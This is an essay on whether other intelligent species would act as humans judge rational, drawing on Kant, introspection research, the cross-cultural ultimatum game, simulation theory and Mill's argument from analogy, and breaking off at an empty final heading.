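# Predicting how other intelligent species would act from our own rationality, and whether this begs the question

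## The inference from ourselves to other intelligent species

The argument from our own case is the inference that another intelligent species would do what we, on reflection, would find it rational to do. People rely on it because they have nothing better. Humans know of no other species that reasons as they do, so nobody has observed how one acts. The inference belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and evidence, and to the philosophy of mind. It uses the one kind of mind that humans know from the inside to draw conclusions about minds that nobody has met.

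In an example we can call the contact case, astronomers on a planet a hundred light years away pick up radio transmissions from Earth and rule out every natural explanation. Their civilisation can answer, stay silent or attack. A message or a weapon would take at least a century to arrive, so the two sides cannot talk things over before one of them acts.

Most people who think about the contact case begin by imagining that they received the signal themselves. Someone who would feel curious predicts an answer, while someone who would worry about strangers with unknown weapons predicts silence or a first strike. Kant even held, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, that we can represent a thinking being only by putting ourselves in its place. This habit misled Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi. *Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski 2025) recounts that early in the twentieth century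 all three thought they had detected radio signals from Mars, and Marconi believed the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. They worked at frequencies of a few kilohertz, and radio waves at those frequencies cannot pass through the Earth's ionosphere. All three had imagined Martians using the newest human technology, and Marconi had imagined them using a human code as well.

### Four premises and a conclusion

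Written out in full, the argument needs four premises. In what follows, A stands for some course of action, such as answering the signal.

- The self-knowledge premise: in the situation under consideration, we would on reflection do A.
- The source premise: we would do A because we are rational, not because we are human.
- The likeness premise: the other species is rational in the same sense as we are.
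- The situation premise: the other species' goals, beliefs and abilities do not change what the situation calls for.
- The conclusion: the other species would do A.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion, but small doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.8 and treats them as independent should give a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, to the argument being sound. The conclusion itself may be more probable than that, because the other species might do A for reasons of its own even if a premise is false.

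The self-knowledge premise concerns only ourselves, but it is less secure than it looks. Humans have written rules for the reverse of the contact case, in which we detect someone else. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), researchers who confirm a detection should cooperate with international consultations about a response, and until those have finished "no reply should be sent". Waiting therefore looks like the considered human answer. But the rules are voluntary and unenforceable, as Crawford (2026) observes in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, and a single government or a rich enthusiast could ignore them. Other people have considered related choices and reached different conclusions. The model in *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence*,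 in which other societies either want a two-way exchange or want to exploit us, supports sending signals before any detection, though at a rate that falls as the risk rises. We may also misjudge our own motives. Kant thought that even the most strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers our hidden incentives, a remark that Cohen (2008) discusses in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*. We might sincerely report that prudence would keep us silent when the real reason is that nobody wants to be blamed for speaking.

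Even if we know that we would answer, the source premise also requires that reason leads us to do so, rather than some trait of a sociable and inquisitive primate. Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, doubts this. He argues that people who listen for deliberate signals have to assume that other species share the human appetite for enquiry, conquest or colonisation, and he sees no reason to think such traits universal. Another species might hide in order to survive, or might find us uninteresting. Kant raised the same worry about morality. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* (an older English title for his *Groundwork*), he asks by what right we could prescribe to every rational nature something that perhaps holds only under the contingent conditions of humanity. One rough test is whether the case for answering would persuade a being without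 curiosity or loneliness. If it would not, the source premise is false for that action.

The likeness premise can fail even where the source premise holds. A radio telescope is good evidence that its builders can solve problems in physics and engineering, but much weaker evidence that they deliberate about how to respond to strangers. They might respond to a signal automatically, or follow a custom they never examine.

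The situation premise fails when two species reason equally well but face different circumstances. A civilisation that can send radio signals but not physical objects across a hundred light years has two options instead of three. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why we see no sign of aliens, discusses the related possibility that limits on technology affect a civilisation's motives for exploring the Galaxy.

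How a species acts depends on its beliefs as much as its abilities. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that two civilisations cannot learn to understand each other by exchanging signals alone, because learning an unknown language takes interaction in a shared context. Unable to reassure each other, they may fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which each side strikes out of fear of the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 10 to each side and mutual strikes are worth 3 to each. If only one side strikes, it gets 9 and the other gets 0. If one side believes the other will hold back with probability *p*, its expected value is 10*p* from holding back and 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* + 3, from striking. Striking therefore has the higher expected value whenever *p* is below three quarters, even though both sides would prefer peace.

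Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, change one belief and reach the opposite prediction. They argue that a civilisation near enough for us to notice would be a sign of many others that we have not noticed, and that in a game with that many players something may deter attacks. For instance, if bystanders punished aggressors, reducing the value of any strike by 3, striking would be worth only 6*p* and holding back would be better at every *p* above zero. The players are equally rational in both games but have different beliefs about the civilisations around them.

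### Intelligence, agency and two senses of "rational"

In these discussions, intelligence usually means the ability to learn about one's surroundings and find ways to achieve one's goals in many kinds of situation. Crawford avoids the word and writes of "technologically capable entities", because we might hope to detect technology, not intelligence itself. He also avoids "civilisation", because he considers ideas of what counts as one inherently human-centred. In the contact case, we assume the technology from the start and infer the intelligence from it.

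An agent is something that acts on beliefs and goals of its own. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, give the example of someone catching a ball. We explain the catch by citing a desire to catch the ball and a belief about where it is, but we can explain each separate muscle movement by physiology alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a much weaker standard. For him, any behaviour that we can usefully describe in terms of beliefs and desires can be assessed for rationality, so even a thermostat may count as a rational agent. In the contact case, we tacitly treat a whole civilisation as one agent, which is a large simplification, since one operator with a transmitter could answer while the rest of the planet wanted silence.

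Introspection means learning about one's own mental states and reasoning by attending to them directly. It supplies much of the evidence for the self-knowledge premise, but each person can introspect only on their own mind.

The word "rational" causes the most trouble because it can refer to a standard or to a capacity. Melis and Monsó write that to call a belief or an action rational is to say that it meets some normative standard. In this sense, rationality is the set of norms that good reasoning and choice should meet, whoever does the reasoning. Kant uses this sense in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) when he insists that the command not to lie binds all rational beings, not only humans. Rationality as a capacity is the set of reasoning abilities and habits that a creature in fact has. Kant's late work draws a similar distinction, which Clark (2001) quotes in *Kant's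 Aliens*. Kant thought that the human being is an animal with the capability of reason (*animal rationabile*) who can make himself into a rational animal (*animal rationale*), though having the capability does not guarantee that he will.

The argument from our own case can look stronger than it is when "rational" changes meaning partway through. In a short version of the argument, silence is the rational response to a stranger's signal, the others are rational, and therefore the others will stay silent. The first premise is about a standard, namely what a good reasoner should do. The second is easy to accept only if "rational" means having the capacity to reason, because the evidence for it is that the others have built a radio telescope. But a creature can have that capacity and still fall short of the standard, as humans do every day, so the conclusion does not follow.

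Using "rational" in one sense throughout repairs the logic but makes the second step harder to support. If the word refers to the standard both times, the second step is that the others actually choose as they should, and having a telescope is weak evidence of that. If it refers to the capacity both times, the first step is that human habits of reasoning lead to silence, and the second is that creatures we have never seen share those habits.

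A less demanding definition of rationality does not help much. Biologists sometimes call behaviour rational when it is the most effective way to reach a goal. Starlings qualify because they tend to walk to food that is very close and fly to food that is further away, which gets them the most net energy. Melis and Monsó point out that even a digestive system could be assessed for rationality by this measure. Hardly anyone would deny that a species with radio telescopes is rational in this sense, but we cannot predict whether it would answer, hide or attack until we know what it wants. A more demanding definition would predict more, but it would be harder to show that another species meets it.

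### Kant and the missing second species

Kant argued that we cannot determine what is peculiar to humans among rational beings. In *The character of the species*, the last part of his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he explains that to describe a species, we place it under a concept it shares with other known species, then name the property that sets it apart. For humans, the shared concept would be that of a rational being, and "terrestrial" would mark the difference. But we know of no rational beings from anywhere else, and only experience of two rational species could settle what is peculiar to ours, so Kant calls the problem "absolutely insoluble". He concludes that we can say only that the human being has a character which he creates himself, by perfecting himself according to ends he chooses.

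Kant's aim was to understand humans, but the lack of a second known rational species is also an obstacle to anyone who reasons from humans to other species. The source premise requires us to separate what comes from our being rational from what comes from our being human, and the obvious way to do that would be to compare two rational species.

Kant had no specimens of other intelligent species, but he was firmly convinced that other worlds have inhabitants, as Losch (2016) relates in *Kant's wager*. In an early treatise on cosmology, he took the human being as his reference point and adjusted for temperature, arguing that minds grow quicker and clearer with distance from the sun. The inhabitants of the outer planets would therefore marvel at Newton as we would at a clever ape. In the *Anthropology*, Kant uses aliens more carefully, imagining rational beings who can think only aloud. He says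 it is hard to see how they could live in peace unless they were as pure as angels. Cohen reads the example as a lesson about humans, whose habit of concealing their thoughts looks like a vice but makes society possible. The example also bears on prediction, since a forecast that took human secrecy for granted would go wrong for beings who reason but cannot keep a plan to themselves.

### Who relies on the inference

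The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the most familiar use of this inference. According to Djorgovski, those who search for radio or laser signals assume that other civilisations want to announce themselves, that they would do so with the technology of mid-twentieth-century Earth, and that we could understand the result. He finds this highly unlikely, though he does not want the searches to stop. *Communication with aliens, as an opening of the horizon* (2013) argues that SETI looks for beings with our type of mentality, who could be our partners in science, because it combines the scientific ambition to reach beyond any one community with a human tendency to project a double of oneself onto others. However, a radio search does not need the full argument, since it can succeed if a few civilisations transmit, whatever the typical one does.

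The inference also appears in debates on the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is common and the absence of any sign of it. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" in a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. As Crawford sets out the reasoning, planets are common, the laws of nature are the same everywhere, and life appeared early on Earth. Rocky planets in the Galaxy are on average about 7 billion years old, while Earth is 4.5 billion years old. If life is common and technology takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, other technological species should on average be about 2.5 billion years ahead of us.

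Several proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox predict how other species would behave. The zoo hypothesis, which John Ball put forward in 1973, is that other civilisations are deliberately hiding from us. Crawford considers it the most plausible way to reconcile the existence of many civilisations with our lack of evidence for them, but he sees no reason why they would all follow the same rule. If the argument from our own case worked, it would supply that reason, because a response that was rationally required of one species would be required of every species in the same situation.

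Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that an extraterrestrial civilisation, whatever it ultimately wants, would share the instrumental goals of other intelligent agents, and he names self-preservation and acquiring resources. Agents pursue instrumental goals because they help achieve other goals. Djorgovski is wary of inferring from this that such a civilisation would conquer the Galaxy. He sees that inference as projecting the European conquests of the age of discovery onto minds that may be vastly more evolved than ours.

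Theorists of cooperation between distant agents probably rely most on this inference. They hold that two parties who can never communicate may still act for each other's benefit if each can treat its own decision as evidence of what the other will decide. Its decision is evidence of this only if the two reason alike.

The main objection to the argument from our own case is that it begs the question, meaning that nobody would have reason to accept its premises without already accepting its conclusion. The premises are that reason produces our choice and that another species shares this reason. We know of no other species that reasons as we do, so our only ground for accepting these premises seems to be a prior belief that other intelligent species would act as we would.

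## Introspection and putting oneself in another's place

When people imagine receiving the signal in the contact case, what they find they would do is evidence for the self-knowledge premise, and their explanation of why they would do it is evidence for the source premise. Psychologists have tested such explanations for half a century, with mixed results.

### How well people know their own reasons

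Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before choosing. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

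In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

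If introspection shows people their own reasons, they should be better than outsiders at explaining their choices. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, rated the applicant on four qualities, and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such facts would influence people. Participants' reports correlated with the real effects at −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant, 0.14 for her sympathy, 0.11 for her flexibility, and 0.94 for her intelligence. The observers did about as badly on the first three, and their guesses about intelligence correlated at 0.98.

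Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons usually judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, instead of looking inward. These theories happen to be right about how people judge intelligence, because the culture teaches clearly what counts as a sign of it.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded several weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and none of the studies shows that people could never report accurately. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, added that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

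In a later experiment, people gave reasons for choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when later interviews were counted. In most of the other cases, they explained the choice as if they had made it. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones, and some named features that only the swapped-in face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. In a follow-up with 80 more people, Johansson, Hall and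 colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, compared the wording of real and swapped explanations by computer and found very few differences.

People may have noticed the swaps and been too polite to say so. Johansson told The Psychologist's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but newer evidence suggests that many people notice without saying so. In a Singaporean replication, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants spoke up at only 16.9% of swaps, but three quarters had mentioned at least one by the time they had answered a general question about problems with the task. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) used a computer version with colour photographs and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Only 10 of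 41 people mentioned the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it afterwards. Pupils also widened at swaps that people didn't report. Many who had kept quiet thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

These findings weaken the case for choice blindness, though less so for faces, which the original study used. When Grassi and colleagues used faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported at the time. The findings also do little to make stated reasons more credible. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never reported a swap, eight knew their own preferences but, by their own account, still gave reasons for pictures they had not chosen, and did so fluently.

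The best evidence for introspection comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Afterwards they said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies about homes, and 0.57 in a third about films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid more for being accurate, still did worse than the participant, so participants were drawing on something that observers could not see. Participants were less good at saying which method they had used to combine the attributes.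 Between 35% and 47% got it fully right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

The stocking study and the housing study are fairly easy to reconcile. In the housing study, Morris's participants had every attribute in front of them and had been told to pay attention to how they were choosing. In the stocking study, the influence was a stocking's position on the table, which nobody regards as a reason to buy it. People can often say how they weighed the considerations they had in mind, but they are poor at detecting influences that they would not accept as reasons. In the contact case, we could probably tell whether fear had outweighed curiosity. We would be much less likely to notice that we favoured silence because the previous speaker had, or because our colleagues were watching.

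The contact case is also imaginary, which makes introspection even less reliable. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger in distress when other witnesses were present. People who read a description of these experiments predicted that the presence of other witnesses would not affect what they themselves did.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to Nisbett and Wilson, defends introspection by limiting what it covers. On this view, people can introspect their deciding but not its causes, and the shoppers were wrong about the causes. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not help the source premise, because the premise that reason rather than human nature produces our choice is a claim about causes.

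### Reporting a reason and endorsing a norm

Nisbett and Wilson did find some people who described their own judgements fairly well. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say roughly how much weight they gave to a test score or an earnings ratio. But they had learned in training how much weight to give such things. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the psychologists and stockbrokers could probably have given the same answers before seeing a single patient or share, by remembering the rules.

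The same ambiguity affects what people say about the contact case. Someone who says "I would stay silent, because answering would be reckless" may be reporting what would move them, or stating a norm they endorse, whether or not it would move them. A smoker who says that the rational thing is to stop sincerely endorses a norm but isn't predicting that they will stop.

The four-premise argument from our own case needs the introspective report. If we would stay silent out of embarrassment, the fact that we also endorse a norm of prudence is irrelevant to the source premise. Someone could instead argue from the norm alone, but would then have to show that the other species follow it. Introspection would not help with that argument, because a norm needs a justification and examining one's own mind cannot provide one.

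Both versions depend on our ability to tell a requirement of reason from a habit of the people we grew up with, but the two can feel the same when we introspect.

### What seems rational in fifteen societies

Economists study this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers a share of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and otherwise both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible. But university students in industrial countries usually offer between 40% and 50%, and often refuse offers below 20%. Most of them find it obvious that a tiny offer is insulting and an even split is sensible.

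Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), had anthropologists run the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, usually with at least a day's wages at stake. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders rejected only one of 21 offers, although about half the offers were for a fifth of the money or less. Many seemed to think it was just bad luck that they weren't the proposer. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders rejected offers of more than half the money.

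The researchers found that behaviour in the game often resembled daily life. Lamalera's hunters need large crews to catch a whale, and they divide the meat by detailed rules. In much of New Guinea, accepting a gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, so a generous offer from a stranger can be unwelcome. Differences in how much people buy and sell in markets and how much they gain by cooperating outside the family accounted for about two thirds of the variation between groups. People did not play as the purely selfish model predicts in any of the fifteen societies.

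These results don't show that the groups reason differently. A Gnau player who refuses a large gift to avoid a large debt is reasoning well from what he knows about gifts. But someone who predicts his choice by asking what they themselves would find rational may get it wrong. A student who finds it obvious that nobody would refuse 60% is relying mostly on local expectations without noticing them. All fifteen societies are also human. If people can mistake custom for reason when predicting other humans, they could more easily do so with a species that shares none of their history.

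### Kant on representing another thinker

We can introspect only our own minds. To think about another mind, we imagine ourselves in its place, and Kant argued that we have no alternative. His argument is in the Paralogisms, the chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason* that attacks "rational psychology", the attempt to work out the nature of the soul from the thought "I think" alone.

Kant admits that it seems strange for a condition of my own thinking to hold for everything that thinks. He explains that outer experience never presents us with a thinking being. We see bodies move and hear the sounds they make, but the only thinking we experience directly is our own. We can therefore represent something else as a thinker only by transferring our own consciousness to it. Kant remarks that no other kind of inquiry requires this.

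Rational psychologists argued that the soul must be a single, indivisible thing. If each word of a verse were in the mind of a different being, they said, nobody would be thinking the verse, so a whole thought must belong to one simple thinker. Kant replies that concepts alone cannot establish this, since they don't rule out that a thought might be the joint product of many substances, as the motion of a body is the joint motion of its parts. We insist on a single thinker because we are putting ourselves in its place, and nobody can imagine their own "I" divided into pieces. Kant warns that this is a fact about how we represent thinkers, and that we have no right to treat it as knowledge of thinking beings in general.

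The warning applies to the contact case, where we picture a whole civilisation as one mind that hears the signal and decides what to do. If Kant is right, we would picture any civilisation this way, so finding it easy to do so is no evidence that the picture is accurate. We would still see one mind making a decision even if the society's actions emerged from millions of members, none of whom had ever considered the whole question.

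Kant also holds that we may transfer to other thinkers only the form of thinking, the "I think" that can accompany any judgement. He says that whatever we learn by observing our own thoughts is empirical psychology, and can never establish how thinking beings in general must be. We learn about our curiosity and our fear of strangers by observation, so on his account we are not entitled to attribute them to every thinker.

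### Introspection by analogy and Morgan's canon

George Romanes, a younger friend of Charles Darwin, tried to turn putting oneself in another's place into a scientific method. In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), he started from the operations of his own mind and the behaviour they led to. When he found similar behaviour in an animal, he inferred similar mental operations. Psychologists now call this method introspection by analogy. Like Kant, Romanes had only human mental states to reason from, but this troubled him much less. He accepted that an insect's mind might differ widely from a human's, but he thought the best conception we could form of it was one modelled on the only mental states we know.

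Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, sets out the inference in steps. The animal and I behave in the same way. My behaviour usually comes from a certain mental process, so the animal's must come from the same process. The conclusion does not follow, because one kind of behaviour can have several causes, even among humans. Karin-D'Arcy's example is a driver who moves off when the traffic light turns green. An onlooker cannot tell whether the driver understands that the cross traffic has stopped, is following a learned routine, or has found out that drivers who wait get honked at.

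In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, known as Morgan's canon, that we should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Morgan had watched his fox terrier learn by accident to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

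Morgan still relied on introspection. As Karin-D'Arcy explains, he thought interpreting an animal takes two inductions. We first use introspection to work out which mental processes accompany a behaviour in ourselves, breaking them down into parts instead of trusting our first impression. We then use those processes to interpret the animal. An error in the first induction carries over into the second, so the evidence about stockings and swapped photographs matters here too. In 1903 Morgan added that the canon allows explanations in terms of higher processes when we have independent evidence that the animal has them.

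The primatologist Frans de Waal takes the opposite view about chimpanzees. He argues that if their social behaviour resembles ours, the simplest assumption is that the psychology behind it is similar too, because otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour in two different ways. This argument does not apply to a species from another planet, because it depends on common ancestry. Two species that evolved separately would have arrived at any shared behaviour by different routes anyway.

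In the contact case, Morgan's canon would let us infer engineering skill from a radio telescope, but not deliberation like ours. However, the canon is human-centred. Karin-D'Arcy points out that Morgan took other animals to have the same range of mental functions as humans, perhaps cut short at some point. Because the canon is a rule about how far up the human scale to place another creature, it gives no guidance about abilities that are not on that scale.

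### Simulation theory

In the 1980s, the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman argued that people ordinarily understand each other by putting themselves in the other's place. Their opponents held that we predict other people using a mostly unspoken theory of how minds work. On the three philosophers' view, known as the simulation view, we need much less theory because we can experiment with our own minds.

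Suppose we want to predict whether the distant astronomers will answer. We first pretend to have their beliefs and goals: a signal has come from a hundred light years away, and we want our own kind to survive. We then let our ordinary decision-making run on these pretended inputs as it would on real ones, but we don't act on the result. If the result is a decision to keep quiet, we attribute that decision to the astronomers.

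We can put ourselves in another's place without understanding how our own brains work. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that nobody can model another person's brain cell by cell. We can predict other people only because we configure our own brain to imitate theirs, and this works because the two are built alike. He argues that the method fails on a mind with emotions we have never felt, however hard we try. If we rely on simulation, we therefore already assume much of the likeness premise. Success in simulating other people is no evidence that we could simulate an alien.

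Simulation theorists disagree about how much introspection the process needs. Goldman holds that a person must recognise the state the simulation produces before attributing it to someone else, so a failure of introspection could spoil the attribution. Gordon says we shift our point of view and ask, within the pretence, what is to be done, as a chess player might imagine the board from the opponent's side. He denies that this involves any inference from ourselves to the other person. Gordon's version avoids some of the problems with introspection, but it is no better protected against starting the simulation with the wrong beliefs.

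Wrong inputs are a common cause of failure. A good simulation has to leave out everything that we know or want and the other does not, and people are bad at this. Goldman calls such lapses failures of quarantine. In a well-known experiment from 1990, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton had people tap out the rhythm of familiar songs on a table while listeners tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half the songs. Listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their own heads and could not imagine what the tapping was like without it. Marconi made much the same mistake when he heard an M from Mars. (A related bias, the false consensus effect, leads people to overestimate how many others would choose as they do.)

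Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols raised a different objection in the early 1990s. If we predict others by running our own decision-making, our predictions should reproduce its quirks, but people do not foresee them. The readers who expected witnesses to make no difference in an emergency had the same psychology as the people who failed to help, so simulating the decision should have given them the right answer. Stich and Nichols concluded that people must instead be relying on a mistaken theory.

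Heal replied by defending simulation only for the rational relations between thoughts, where one thought gives a reason for another. She held that nobody should expect it to capture the effects of tiredness, drugs or the arrangement of a shop display. Within those limits, she considered it nearly unavoidable. To work out what someone will conclude about a problem in arithmetic, I have to think about the arithmetic. A theory of how minds handle numbers would be no substitute, because a theory covering everything people might think about would have to contain everything they might know.

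Heal's narrower claim shows which parts of the argument from our own case are most likely to hold. If the distant astronomers know how far away Earth is and how fast light travels, we can do the calculation ourselves and predict that they will expect a reply to their message to take two centuries. We can predict in the same way whatever else follows from beliefs and goals we have good reason to attribute to them. But we cannot work out their goals by reasoning on their behalf, including whether they care about a reply that none of them may live to receive. Heal's account also applies only to creatures whose thoughts are rationally related in ways we can follow, and the likeness premise is that the other species' thoughts are related in this way.

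### Mirror-imaging and the lighthouse beacon

Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, warns intelligence analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) against mirror-imaging, which means filling gaps in their knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as their own country would in the same circumstances. One of his examples is from 1977, when American agencies saw evidence of a possible nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about South Africa, dismissed the evidence because they thought the country had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful.

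Heuer allows that an analyst may have to reason this way when there is no information about how the other side thinks. He advises doing so only as a last resort and learning more about the other country. We cannot learn more about a species we have never met, so reasoning this way is often the only option.

Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues that the founders of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence made this error by attributing their own values to something wholly foreign. They expected an advanced civilisation to set up a beacon to welcome newcomers like us into what the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison called in 1959 the "community of intelligence". Searches since 1960 have found no such beacon.

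The charge is fair when applied to the goal Cocconi and Morrison assumed, but less fair when applied to their choice of frequency. They proposed that a beacon would transmit at 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen gives off radio waves, because any radio astronomer anywhere would know it. Heal's account supports this kind of step, since it follows from physics that both sides must have learned and from a goal that the argument has already assumed. They did project their own values in assuming that goal. As scientists who valued open exchange with distant colleagues, they supposed that others would value it enough to run a transmitter for a very long time without an answer.

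Sceptics can also project human assumptions onto aliens. Lane quotes several who reject the idea that aliens are already visiting Earth because nobody would make such a demanding journey only to hide. Isaac Asimov wrote in 1968 that if visitors wanted to make contact, they would. Lane thinks such remarks assume pilots in large ships, with human lifespans and a human sense of what is worth the trip. His own theory of how visitors would behave starts instead from goals that he thinks any rational agent would have. Even if Lane is right that the sceptics' objection rests on human assumptions, that does not show that aliens are here.

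Djorgovski thinks imagined aliens reflect the people who imagine them. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli thought he saw a network of lines on Mars and called them channels. English translators rendered the word as "canals", and Percival Lowell, who founded an observatory in Arizona and published three books on the subject, took them for a vast irrigation system. Other observers saw the lines too, but space probes confirmed in the 1960s that they were an optical illusion. H. G. Wells's Martians, who appeared while the canals were still a popular idea, invaded Earth much as Europeans had invaded other continents.

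Djorgovski suspects that human minds, having formed in one environment, may be unable to imagine what would develop in another, however hard people try. He prefers searches that depend only on mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory, which he thinks may be the only universal subjects. For example, any civilisation that uses energy gives off waste heat, and astronomers can look for that heat without first deciding what the civilisation's members want.

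## What can be learned from a single known case

Astronomers can search for waste heat from alien technology without knowing how its makers think. Predicting whether those makers would answer a signal is harder, because it depends on the likeness premise, which is that they are rational in the same sense as we are. To support this premise, we can generalise only from the human case. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have argued about whether generalising from one case can be reasonable, mostly in debates about how each of us knows that other people have minds.

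### Mill's argument for other minds

In 1865 John Stuart Mill asked how he knew that the walking and speaking figures around him had thoughts and feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes his answer as a statement of the argument from analogy. Mill observed a sequence in himself in which something happens to his body, he has a feeling, and he acts. For example, he burns his hand, feels pain and cries out. In other people he could observe the burn and the cry but not the pain. Since his own burns made him cry out only by causing pain, he concluded that something must connect the two in other people as well, and he supposed that it was also pain. Mill compared this with Newton's reasoning that the force that holds the planets in their orbits is the one that makes an apple fall. Newton did not have to rule out every other force, because he needed no other to explain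 the orbits.

Critics objected that Mill was generalising from one person. In section 293 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who says he knows what "pain" means only from his own case. That person has to suppose the same of everybody else, and Wittgenstein asks, "how can I generalize the one case so irresponsibly?" He compares this to everyone having a box that nobody else can look into. They all call what is in their box a "beetle", though the boxes might contain different things.

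Wittgenstein was writing about how words get their meaning, whereas the philosopher John Dupré, quoted in Benham's *Analogies and Other Minds* (2009), makes an objection about evidence. He argues that someone who had come across one radio would be wrong to conclude that all hard rectangular objects make complicated noises. One case is a small sample, but Dupré's main complaint is that we usually have no reason to think it is typical.

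A. J. Ayer replied that he had observed his own mental states accompanying his behaviour countless times. This doesn't help much, because all those observations come from one person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older article *Other Minds* points out, they support at most the conclusion that a lot of human behaviour goes with mental states, which could be true even if some people had no minds.

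In 1972, Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson accepted that the argument rests on one case but denied that this is a defect. They thought that one case is sometimes enough to establish that one thing causes another, and that each of us can establish the link between mental states and behaviour from our own experience. Benham defends the argument in a similar way, by distinguishing the size of a sample from how representative it is. We need fewer cases when a population varies less, so a chemist can learn about gold in general from an experiment on one lump, because lumps of gold hardly vary.

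### From another human to another species

Hyslop later argued that we should start from the brain rather than from the link between mental states and behaviour. If you and I both cry out, those are similar effects, but they can have different causes, as with the driver who moves off at a green light. Similar causes, however, have similar effects. My brain states cause my mental states, and your brain is like mine, so your brain states should cause mental states like mine.

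Hyslop's repair works for humans because we know that their brains are alike, but it does not work for the astronomers in the contact case, because nobody has examined their brains and they may not have any. Our only evidence is a radio telescope they made, so we would have to infer a similar cause from a similar effect, which is the step Hyslop distrusted.

There are also far fewer similarities to rely on. Benham holds that the strength of an analogy depends on how many relevant similarities and differences the two things have. Another human has my anatomy, my ancestry and much the same upbringing. The astronomers share some physics and engineering with us, and we can't list the differences. The conclusion is also more ambitious. Mill wanted to show that other people have thoughts and feelings, whereas the argument from our own case has to show that another species would make a particular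 choice.

Many philosophers now prefer to argue that other minds are the best explanation of what other people do. Robert Pargetter, who defended this view in 1984, thought it does not rely on one's own case at all. The argument may also apply to species whose behaviour and thoughts are unlike ours, so it supports the conclusion that somebody designed the distant telescope better than Mill's argument does. But Pargetter had to dismiss rival explanations, including the possibility that other people have mental states of an entirely different nature from his own. Although that is far-fetched for one's neighbours, it is a serious possibility for another species.

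### Students wearing sandwich boards

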